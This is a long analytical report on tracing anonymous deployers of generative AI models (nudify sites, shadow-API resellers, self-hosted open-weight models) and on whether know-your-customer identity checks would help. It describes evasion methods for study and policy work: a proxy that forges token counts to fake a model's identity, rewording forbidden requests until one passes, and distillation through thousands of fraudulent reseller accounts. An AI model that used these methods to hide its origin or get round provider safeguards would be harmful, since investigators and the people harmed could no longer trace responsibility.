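# Tracing anonymous deployers of generative AI models, and whether know-your-customer rules would help

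## The steps in tracing a deployer, and where they fail

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Some people use them to defraud or harass others, or to make sexual images of people without their consent, and many of these users hide who they are. A deployer is the person or organisation that puts a model to use, whether through an app, a website, an automated agent or private use. A deployer is anonymous if neither the people harmed nor the authorities know their real identity. The attribution gap is the difference between knowing that a harmful output exists and knowing who is responsible for it.

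One proposal for narrowing that gap is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which legally requires sellers to identify their customers, check their identities, watch for warning signs and keep records. Banks have had such duties for decades. The proposal would extend them to companies that sell access to models or rent out computing power. How much that would achieve depends on where tracing breaks down, so it helps to follow one case from start to finish.

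### One case in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a nurse learns that a sexual image of her is going round a messaging group. Someone copied a holiday photograph from her social media page, uploaded it to a website and paid about a dollar for a version showing her without clothes. The website gives no company name or address.

Sites of this type, usually called nudify sites, are common. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found 181 websites that would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into sexual material, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The nurse has to find both the customer who uploaded the picture and the operator of the site. The operator can do the same to thousands of others, and may hold the only records that would identify the customer.

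Reaching the operator takes five steps: linking the output to the service that made it, the service to an account, the account to a recorded name, and the recorded name to a real person, then obtaining a remedy against that person.

Tracing an output to the service that made it is already hard. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed the city attorney, David Chiu, who called it "almost impossible" to tell which website made a given image. Chiu gave this as one reason victims have found almost no help in the law. Suppose, though, that the nurse is lucky and someone in the group names the site.

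The next step looks easier, because someone had to open accounts with suppliers to register the website's address, rent a server and take payments. These suppliers are few and mostly well known. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and shields sites from attack, served 104 of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 181 sites, and Namecheap had registered the addresses of 65. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* traced hosting or delivery at 62 of 85 such sites to Amazon or Cloudflare. On 53 of the 85, customers could sign in with a Google account, which gives Google some record of the customers too.

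Each supplier can then look up the name on its account, but that name may not lead to a person. One of the busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample has company registrations in England, one of them at a home address in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law. One company collects the money and another provides the service. Of the 14 companies the researchers could identify across the sample, none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. The other operators disclosed no company.

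Learning a deployer's real name does not guarantee a remedy. By February 2026, a year and a half after Chiu filed suit, eight defendants had received the court papers and two had settled. Chiu's office expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant never responds, against at least three more. It was still trying to deliver papers to another. A default judgment against a company abroad may be worth very little to the nurse.

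Each step depends on the one before, so modest failure rates compound quickly. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole trace would succeed 0.8⁵ of the time, or about one time in three. Identity checks mainly help with two steps, linking the account to a name and the name to a person. If they made both steps certain, the success rate would rise to 0.8³, or about one in two. The 80% figure is invented, and real steps are not independent, since an operator who is careful at one step tends to be careful at the others. But the example shows why even perfect identity checks would leave many cases unsolved.

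### No record, a false record, a record out of reach

A step can fail because no record exists, because the record is false, or because the record is true but the person asking cannot get access to it. These failures need different fixes, but proposals often treat them as one problem.

Payment records for nudify sites can be false. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that Clothoff, a well-known nudify site, collected money through seller accounts on G2A, a video game marketplace, and disguised the sales as game content, so G2A's records of those sales were wrong. Even accurate records can mislead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes a site that recruits "dealers" to take customers' money through their own accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services and pass it on. A payment company that checked every dealer's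 passport would have accurate records of the dealers but still wouldn't know who the operator was.

Records out of reach are just as common. On 144 of the 181 sites, about 80%, a privacy service hid the details of whoever had registered the address. The nurse cannot see those details, and a police officer can see them only if the holder grants a request. Nobody outside can tell how many of the 144 hidden records are true.

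A KYC duty creates records where there were none and makes false ones harder to enter, but it doesn't give anyone access to them. A court order gives access to a record, but that doesn't identify the deployer if the name on it is made up. The nurse needs both the KYC check and the court order to work for the same account.

### Four kinds of anonymous deployer

Which companies hold records depends on how the deployer gets at the model.

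Some deployers buy access directly from a model provider, a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. Providers usually sell access through a model API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The provider can see the account, the payment details, the internet address of the connection and often the requests themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic was also preparing in June 2026 to ask some users of its Claude models for government-issued identity documents and, in some cases, a selfie. Tracing can fail at this step if the deployer uses false accounts. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Chinese AI companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts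 to pass their own customers' prompts to Claude and present the answers as their own.

If the allegation is right, those customers were also users behind a reseller, though they did not know it. A reseller buys model access or computing power and sells it on, so the original seller never sees the end user. An app built on someone else's model hides its users in much the same way. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models on the intermediary's own credentials, often in countries where the provider does not sell. People with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was written.

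The provider's logs therefore lead to a reseller who may be as anonymous as the user. If the reseller has mislabelled the model, an investigator who relies on the label could ask a provider to search its logs for an output its model never produced. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of these endpoints with a method that identifies models from their answers, and 11 did not match the model on the label. The method is probabilistic and does not prove which model was running. Using a reseller is not suspicious in itself, since Zhang and colleagues found these 17 services in 187 academic papers.

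The hypothetical website most likely belongs to neither group. Nudify tools typically run on general-purpose image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files and run them without an account with the maker. An operator who does this on rented machines leaves records with a compute provider, a company that rents out servers or AI chips. The provider knows who pays, or at least what name the payer gave, and which server it assigned. Unless it looks inside the server, it does not know what the model is producing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early proposal for identity checks at compute providers, covers training the most powerful models but not running them day to day.

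When operators run a model on their own machines, no model provider or server rental company has them as a customer to identify. An internet service provider knows who subscribes to the connection, but that helps only if the output can be tied to that connection. Many operators run models privately. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran open-weight models through a program called Ollama and were reachable from the public internet. The researchers could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the results, depending on the method.

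SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of this infrastructure as anonymous, but that figure is the share on unclassified networks, and the owners of those machines might still be found. Classifying a network gives investigators a company to ask, but doesn't identify the person responsible. Many machines in this infrastructure also answer requests from strangers without a password, so an attacker can generate material on someone else's computer. A correct trace would then lead to that computer's owner, who is also a victim.

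| How the deployer gets at the model | Who holds records | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, through a model API, under a false identity | Model provider, payment company | The record is false |
| Through a reseller or app | Reseller or app; the model provider holds only the reseller's account | The reseller kept no record, or nobody can reach the reseller |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Compute provider, payment company | The record is false, or sits with a company abroad that will not share it |
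| Open-weight model on its own machines | Internet service provider, for the connection only | No record of the model's use exists |

Deployers mix these routes. But anyone who offers a model to the public through a website also needs a domain name, which leaves another record with its seller.

### What banks do

The mature form of KYC comes from banking. US law, as Egan and Heim summarise it, requires financial institutions to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, look harder at the risky ones, find and verify the beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. For a site like the one in the nurse's case, the most important step is finding the beneficial owner, which US rules define as any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. A seller looking for the owner can't stop when it learns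 that its customer is a firm in Belize, and has to keep looking until it identifies a person.

Banks have found this difficult. Customers can still hide ownership behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. US banks must report cash dealings above $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

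All this is harder for sellers of model access than for banks. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that checks designed for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Sellers of API access instead face huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. A customer who can open a new account in minutes can split activity across accounts, much as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reporting rules, a practice known as structuring.

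### Why domain names are a useful comparison

The market for domain names, such as example.com, is a closer match because its customers are strangers who buy online, pay little and may live anywhere. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, describes the parties in *Domain Name Industry*. A registry keeps the database for one ending, such as .com or .dk. A registrar sells names under that ending, sometimes through resellers. The buyer, called the registrant, must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023).

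These details make up the registration data, which most people still call Whois after the old public lookup service. For generic endings such as .com, ICANN (2025) replaced that service in January 2025 with one that can show different amounts of data to different people. A registrant can also use a privacy or proxy service to keep their contact details off public display, and the nurse who looks up the website will probably find one of these services.

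Each domain registry sets the rules for names under its own ending, so one can require proof of identity while another accepts whatever details the buyer gives. Researchers have used these differences to measure the effect of identity checks, which nobody can yet do for model access. Registrars are also accountable for the registration services their resellers provide, but model access has no such rule in practice. Shadow APIs resell access in breach of the model provider's terms, and the provider may not know they exist.

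The comparison with domain names has one serious weakness, which is that a downloaded model works without a registry entry. A domain name needs one to work, so the registry always has a record to check and can switch the name off. People copy, compress, retrain and share model files, and every copy works whether or not anyone has recorded who holds it. Evidence from domain names therefore applies most directly to customers of model providers, and somewhat less to people who rent machines. It barely applies to models on private computers, unless the operator puts up a website.

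### Two meanings of accountability

People who call for accountability in these cases may want to find the person who did the harm, or to hold a company responsible for its part even if that person is never found. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, count eleven kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images, including training datasets, search engines, app stores and payment processors. They also note that several US state laws make it a crime to create such images but don't clearly define who in that chain counts as the creator.

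*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), an essay on AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, draws on two older ideas that help to separate these cases. In a "responsibility gap", a machine does harm that nobody controlled or foresaw, so no one seems to be to blame. In the nurse's case, by contrast, the operator is plainly to blame but hidden. A "many hands" problem arises when many parties contribute to a harm and none is clearly answerable, which describes the companies that registered, hosted and delivered the website.

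People disagree about whether those companies should be held responsible. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue stresses that nothing suggests the infrastructure companies know what they are supporting, and it seems harsh to punish a registrar for one customer among millions. Ignorance is a weaker defence once someone has told the company. A KYC duty applies sooner, because a company that skips the checks is at fault even if no one finds the customer. After Bellingcat exposed the disguised Clothoff sales, G2A suspended the sellers and referred accounts to the legal authorities. The suspension immediately cut off a source of money without anyone needing to know who the sellers were, but the referral could lead to a person only if the account details were true.

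## Working back from an output to the service or server behind it

A supplier can look up an account only after someone has worked out which supplier to ask. The nurse has to get from a picture in a messaging group to the name of a company. Most of the methods available to her identify a tool or service, and one, matching the output against a provider's logs, can identify an account. None identifies a person by itself, because the person's name comes only from whatever details the account holder gave when signing up.

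### Saving the file

A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's attached data, and messaging apps often remove that data when they compress a picture for sending. So the nurse should ask whoever posted the picture for the earliest copy, and write down the web address, the sender's username and the time. She should also compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so she can later show that the copy she hands over is the one she saved. Anyone who finds a sexual picture that may show a child should go straight to the police instead, because even holding a copy can be a crime.

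### Marks inside the file

Some AI services attach a signed record to each file they make. The best-known records of this kind are Content Credentials, which describe a file's origin, history and changes. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls them tamperproof, but although the digital signature exposes any change to the record, anyone can delete the whole record, and a screenshot of the file won't include it. If the record survives, its signature normally points to the company whose tool made the file. An investigator learns nothing from a missing record, since most ordinary photographs have none either.

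A watermark is harder to lose because it sits in the content itself, as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a slight bias in a text's choice of words, which the provider's detector looks for. Heavy editing can destroy it, as can rewording a text or redrawing a picture with a second model. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the European Union's voluntary code for AI companies, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They accept that no single technique is currently good enough, and ask for both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio and video. Very short text needs no watermark, and they concede that detection may be less reliable in passages of a few hundred words than in very long ones.

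There is no agreed way yet to measure how often these marks fail. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets companies rely on their own documented tests. False alarms are a particular concern because each company's detector finds only its own watermark, so an investigator has to try several. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of images (an invented figure), the chance of at least one false alarm across ten independent detectors would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. One positive result in ten tries is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the investigator should look for corroborating evidence.

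The nurse's picture probably has neither mark. A nudify site operator who runs an open-weight model controls the software that would add the marks, and has good reason to leave them out.

### Recognising a model from its behaviour

Without a mark, an investigator can still compare the output with what known models produce. Most methods with published accuracy figures need a live service to question, so they can't work from one saved output. LLMmap, a 2025 tool, sends a service eight prepared questions and classifies the model from its answers. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that it was right more than 95% of the time on 42 models.

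That figure holds for the models LLMmap was trained on, all released before July 2024. Xi put the same eight questions to two newer models from one maker, three times each. In 14 of the 16 model-question pairs, the answers changed between identical attempts, and they could not be used to tell the two versions apart.

Xi's own four-stage protocol, published in August 2026, relies on evidence that is harder for an operator to disguise. The test case was Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August with no maker named. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Users tried about 300 times to get the model to reveal its origin, and none of the attempts worked.

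**Stage 0** uses archived web pages to recover what the listing declared at launch, because listings change and a comparison with later figures can miss a true match. Ox Alpha's listing gave a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1,048,576 tokens, or word pieces, but the finished product had 1,310,720.

**Stage 1** compares those settings with those of every other model in the catalogue. Of 422 models, 48 had the same context window, and the 6 of those that also had the same limit on output length went on to the next stage.

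**Stage 2** tests the tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into tokens. A service normally reports the token count of each request, including any hidden instructions the operator has added before the user's text. If T counts tokens, s is the hidden text and u is the user's text, the reported count is T(s) + T(u). When two services share a tokenizer, T(u) is the same for both, so their counts always differ by T(s₁) − T(s₂), however long the user's text is.

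Token counts for Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, differed by 75 on every text Xi used for the comparison. The test needed long texts because an unrelated model also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens on short prompts, though its gap varied between 69 and 77 over the full set. With short prompts alone, the test would have accepted five models, three of them wrongly. With the full set, it accepted two, both from the right family, and rejected the other six.

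Stage 3 examines the model's behaviour, such as its answers about recent events, its handling of images and its error messages. Xi treats this as the weakest evidence, and it did point to an earlier release than the true one.

On 23 August the evidence suggested that Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The analysis had correctly identified the maker and version but made no prediction about the variant.

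This is a good result, but it is one case. Xi kept dated files from 23 August but did not deposit the prediction publicly before the reveal, a step the protocol now recommends. A separate effort by hobbyists, with more than 600 requests, reached the same family. Xi also checked ten earlier anonymous releases whose makers are now known, and none of their listings pointed to the wrong maker. That shows the listings are fairly reliable, but not that the protocol would have identified those models without knowing their makers. For another anonymous model, Aurora, the result was "cannot attribute" because too many models shared its settings. For Big Pickle, anonymous for more than eight months, Xi could not get token counts and offered only a low-to-medium-confidence guess.

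An operator can also disguise which model a service uses. Xi built a proxy that served one company's model but reported the token counts of another's, and stage 2 accepted the false identity. Stage 3 caught the proxy only because the model gave its real name when asked. An operator who forged the counts and also instructed the model to hide its name would probably get past both stages.

The protocol identifies who made a model. Ox Alpha's maker also ran the service, so identifying the maker identified the operator. With an open-weight model, the protocol may lead no further than a public download page. It is most useful against the mislabelled resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, because an investigator can use it to learn which provider's logs to request. It cannot help in the nurse's case, because the website provides a picture but no token counts.

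### The website's suppliers

If the harmful output came from a website or an app, anyone can look up some of its suppliers without help from the operator.

| Record | What it gives | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | The registrar, sometimes the registrant | A privacy service in place of the registrant |
| Server address | The company whose network answers for the site | A delivery service such as Cloudflare standing in front of the real host |
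| Payment page or card statement | The payment company and the seller's trading name | Sales disguised as other goods, or collected by middlemen |
| App-store listing | The developer's public name | A front company, or a listing that has already gone |

These lookups identify the companies that hold the operator's accounts. Indicator's tracing of nudify sites suggests that the lookups have a fairly good chance of success, though Cloudflare often delivers a site that another company hosts. Sites run by one operator also tend to share details such as a server address or the identifier of a visitor-counting service. These details can link a site with hidden registration data to one whose data may still be public. Such a link is only suggestive evidence, since unrelated sites often share servers.

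### Matching the output against a provider's logs

When the evidence points to a model provider, the provider can search its stored requests for the output. A passage of fifty words will usually match a single request. An unaltered image file will match exactly, but an edited one needs a looser comparison with more room for error. A match identifies the account and the time, but the account will belong to the victim if the deployer used stolen credentials, or to a reseller if the deployer bought access through one.

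Ansari rates this kind of tracing as already in use at all four providers studied. But across twelve combinations of attacker skill and role, it was adequate in only two, worked partially in two, failed in two, and did not apply in six.

Tracing also depends on how long companies keep their data. The retention periods below come from the companies' customer pages: OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and cloud documentation. The Gemini API figure dates from February 2026, and the others were current in November.

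| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged content | Exempt customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Those OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Those Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, designated models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | Some businesses, for a limited time |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days | None listed |
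| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for abuse checks | Prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Projects the model's maker approves |

For most Google models on Google Cloud, Google logs prompts but doesn't mention logging responses, so an investigator who has only the output has nothing to match it against directly.

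Anthropic designates some models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, as capable enough to need extra safeguards. It keeps the usual 30-day retention period for these models but removes the option of zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and outputs once it has answered. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through.

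OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. If an investigator brings OpenAI an output from such a customer, the company may therefore have nothing to match it against, and the investigator would have to ask the customer, who could be the suspect. OpenAI does keep suspected child abuse images for review, whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic is also building a system that would let customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

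Exempt customers are mostly established businesses that went through an approval process, so few of them will be anonymous deployers. The more likely problem is an anonymous user of an approved customer's app. The provider then holds no content, so tracing that user depends on what the app's operator chose to keep.

### A complaint that arrives too late

Suppose that on 3 March someone uses an account at OpenAI's image API, with the default settings, to make a fake picture of a headteacher taking a bribe. The picture reaches a parents' group on 10 March and the headteacher on 20 March. He goes to the police on 28 March. An officer sends the file to a specialist, who finds OpenAI's watermark on 8 April.

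By day 36, the log entry has expired (on about 2 April), so OpenAI can confirm that its model made the picture but can't say for whom. With a 55-day retention period, the entry would have lasted until 27 April.

Identity checks would not have helped, because the record linking the picture to an account had expired. Even with the customer's passport on file, OpenAI could not have known which customer to look up. A KYC duty that makes sellers keep identity documents for years, but does not require them to keep request logs, would leave the same gap.

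A faster request would have helped, because on 28 March the log still had five days left before deletion. OpenAI deletes API content after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the content, and its API guide also allows longer storage where that is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. The police did not yet know whose model it was, but they could have written to every plausible provider that day asking them to preserve matching records. They lost the case because they followed the natural order and finished identifying the model first.

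On day 36, it might still be possible to trace the image through the original file, if that survives with its signed metadata, which may include the exact time of creation. If the service makes 600 images a minute, or ten a second, a time stamp accurate to the second would leave about ten accounts to examine, provided that OpenAI still had usage records for each request. Taking a screenshot would remove the time stamp but might well leave the watermark intact.

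### What labelling laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form, so that it can be detected as artificial. The article does not require the mark to name the provider, although the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on it list verifying a file's origin as one of the purposes. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

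In practice, a mark that follows the EU Code will often reveal the provider, because signed metadata identifies its signer. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, says companies that sign the Code must also offer free detection tools and make them work together by 2 February 2027, either by passing queries between detectors or by putting a readable signpost in the content showing which detector to use. Investigators would then not need the ten separate tries. Around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss, another law firm. The operator of an anonymous nudify site is unlikely to sign, and a regulator would have to identify the operator before fining it.

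China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, are more useful for tracing. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. Anyone can still remove the hidden label, as with any metadata.

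Neither law requires a mark that identifies the user, and the EU Code generally discourages one. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage richer metadata only if it leaves out privacy-sensitive information, except where that information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, argued during the drafting that people should also be able to have their personal details removed from a file's record. This concern is reasonable, because otherwise someone who films police violence and cleans up the footage with an AI tool would have their name in every copy.

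A content number is a compromise because it means nothing to the public but a provider that has kept its records can connect it to an account, and so can a government that compels the provider. In the headteacher's case, a number in the original file would have identified the account if OpenAI had kept a list of numbers and accounts after deleting the pictures. Such a list takes up far less space than the pictures and reveals much less about the customers.

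## Identity checks by companies that sell model access

When a provider's logs identify an account, the investigator gets the details the customer gave at sign-up. For most accounts, these are an email address, usually a phone number, and a payment card if the customer pays. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for more, sometimes including a passport and a live selfie. How much this helps a trace depends on which customers must show identification and whether the same person is still using the account when the harm happens.

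### What providers ask for

Companies can easily collect basic account details, but users can easily fake them. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to give correct and complete account details, but this requirement does not itself verify them. In mid-2025 Anthropic sent sign-up codes only to phone numbers from countries it serves, and accepted cards but not PayPal or Venmo. Google Cloud requires a payment card even from customers claiming free credit, according to Okta, a sign-in software company that studied the resale of AI accounts in 2026.

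OpenAI began asking developers for identity documents in April 2025. Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* described a new Verified Organisation status, which gave developers who showed a government ID access to the company's most advanced models. Under the broader rules now in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models. Identity verification requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Business verification requires a legal name, an address and often a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records.

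A customer who fails an identity check keeps whatever access they already had, so a developer who is content with the models they can already use may never show ID. However, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for ID as a security measure.

Anthropic started its identity checks in April 2026 and uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to run them. Anthropic asks individuals for an original photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

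It is harder to say which users are asked to verify their identity. The help page mentions access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and other safety measures. In June a spokesperson said that Anthropic asked only a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that they could use the check to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). In November EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that use from a country Anthropic does not serve, or unauthorised resale, can also lead to a check. Anthropic had by then published no total for checks or closures, so nobody outside the company knew what share of its accounts had a verified name.

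Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic can therefore ask any API customer for identification, but neither these terms nor its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* commit it to asking all of them. According to the *Updates*, the clause on verification data that took effect on 8 July 2026 covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans. That clause describes how Anthropic handles consumers' data, and it does not exempt businesses from checks.

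### People the checks turn away

OpenAI and Anthropic both require the original document and reject scans, expired IDs, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences. OpenAI accepts documents only from a list of supported countries, and Anthropic accepts them from "most countries". These rules exclude an honest refugee whose government won't renew a passport but admit a fraudster who has a valid one.

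Users who complete an identity check may still lose their accounts. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who paid for a subscription, submitted a Russian passport when asked, and immediately lost the account. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. In November, some holders of Chinese passports also reported losing their accounts, while others kept theirs. Nobody has established the cause, and Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. The reports may also overstate the pattern, since people who keep their accounts have little reason to post about it.

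OpenAI's customers have complained too. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a paying developer wrote that the verifier had accepted a driving licence but OpenAI had still refused access without giving a reason. According to OpenAI's help page, staff cannot manually override a result or give details of a decision. Anthropic lets people retry the check, ask for help through a form, and appeal a ban.

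One problem is that companies use the same identity check to trace customers and to enforce rules about who may buy. Tracing requires only a true name, so a company should accept any genuine document for that purpose, but a company enforcing those rules may use the document as a reason to refuse the customer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed account creation from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification. People who expect a refusal will avoid showing their documents, and some will buy from an unauthorised reseller, who keeps no record of their true names.

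A lack of identity records can also lead a company to exclude people. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the company suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An email address and a payment card do not reveal nationality. If Anthropic had held passport records for every customer, it could have cut off only foreigners, which would have been better for most of its US customers and no better for anyone else. Verified identity records make such orders much easier to carry out.

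### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone could read that mailbox | Who that was |
| Phone code | Someone could receive messages on that number | Whose number it is |
| Payment card | A bank honoured the payment | Whether the cardholder is the customer, or knows about the charge |
| Photo of an identity document | Someone had the document or a good copy | Whether that was the person named on it |
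| Document with a live selfie | The person on the document was in front of a camera | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Business registration number | A company with those details exists | Who owns it |

A payment card can help trace a customer because the bank that issued it had to identify the cardholder under its own know-your-customer duty. An investigator with a court order can go from the model provider to the bank and get a name the provider never had. This fails if the card was stolen or a middleman paid.

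Firms from countries that Anthropic does not serve had been buying access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic responded with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and its policy now excludes overseas companies controlled from those countries. But a company's legal name, address and registration number don't show who controls it, and neither does the passport of the employee who fills in the form. Anthropic would also have to ask for ownership records, the step that banks find hardest.

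Checking an identity document against a live selfie is the strongest check on the list, but it identifies the person only at the time of the check. Someone else could send the requests over the following months.

### The risk of keeping the documents

An identity record can help a trace only if someone has stored it, and stored records can be exposed in a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had compromised a company handling its customer support, and that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed. The support company held the photos because users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. In June, Anthropic's spokesperson described the company's own identity checks as a way for flagged users to appeal.

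When OpenAI introduced its checks, the forum post *OpenAI Non-Announcement* complained about customers handing over biometric data, predicting that it would leak once a partner firm was hacked or be auctioned once one went bankrupt. According to SC Media, Anthropic's policy covers both the selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry, which the user can't change after a leak as they could a password.

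Anthropic says it asks for the minimum it needs, does not train models on the data, and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law compels it. Persona stores the encrypted images, and Anthropic's staff view them through Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal, without keeping copies. This protects customers from a break-in at Anthropic, but their images could still leak from a contractor, as Discord users' photos did. A specialist like Persona may guard documents better than a support firm, but it also serves many clients, which makes it a more attractive target.

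How long the images are kept matters more than where they are kept. Anthropic sets the retention period, but its help page does not state it and refers readers to the privacy policy. Someone tracing a deployer needs the name, the date of birth and perhaps the document number. A provider doesn't need the selfie to answer a court order two years later, so it could delete the images once it had dealt with any appeal and keep only those text details. Privacy-preserving credentials, which prove a fact about someone without revealing the rest, could further reduce the data it stores.

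### Who is behind a verified account

Suppose a provider matches a series of scam letters to an API account whose owner, a freelance developer, passed the document and selfie check. The developer may have written the letters, but there are also four common ways somebody else could have.

Someone may have stolen the developer's key. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and the provider will normally accept it from anyone who has it. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and ask them to report a compromise promptly, but this doesn't identify the thief. The provider's connection records are more helpful here than the developer's passport, because the thief's requests will usually come from different internet addresses. Such thefts are common enough that Microsoft has gone to court over one. Okta's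 remedy is to replace permanent keys with tokens that expire after a short time, so a stolen one soon stops working.

The developer may instead have passed the check and then sold or lent the verified account to someone else. The investigator then has a real person to question, who may or may not know the buyer's name. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a willing seller can sell only once. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* likewise describes the original rule as tying each developer to a single client organisation.

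A developer may also be reselling access, sending hundreds of strangers' requests through one account. Anthropic's terms forbid resale without the company's approval, and its *Usage Policy* bans routing other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

The last possibility is that the developer runs an app, such as a letter-writing assistant, and one of its users wrote the scam letters. Running such an app breaks no rules, because Anthropic's commercial terms expressly let customers build products for their own users. The Usage Policy also binds those users, and Anthropic can suspend the developer over what they do, but the commercial terms do not require the developer to know who they are.

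An investigator who has only the verified name cannot tell these cases apart. The quickest test is probably to ask the developer for the app's records and compare them with the provider's logs. An honest app maker can match the time of each letter to a user, while a theft victim will find no matching traffic.

### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

The largest published case combined false accounts with resale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The aim was distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

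Anthropic does not sell to China, so the companies got access through commercial resellers. The resellers ran large pools of accounts, some on other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' ordinary requests, which made the copying harder to spot.

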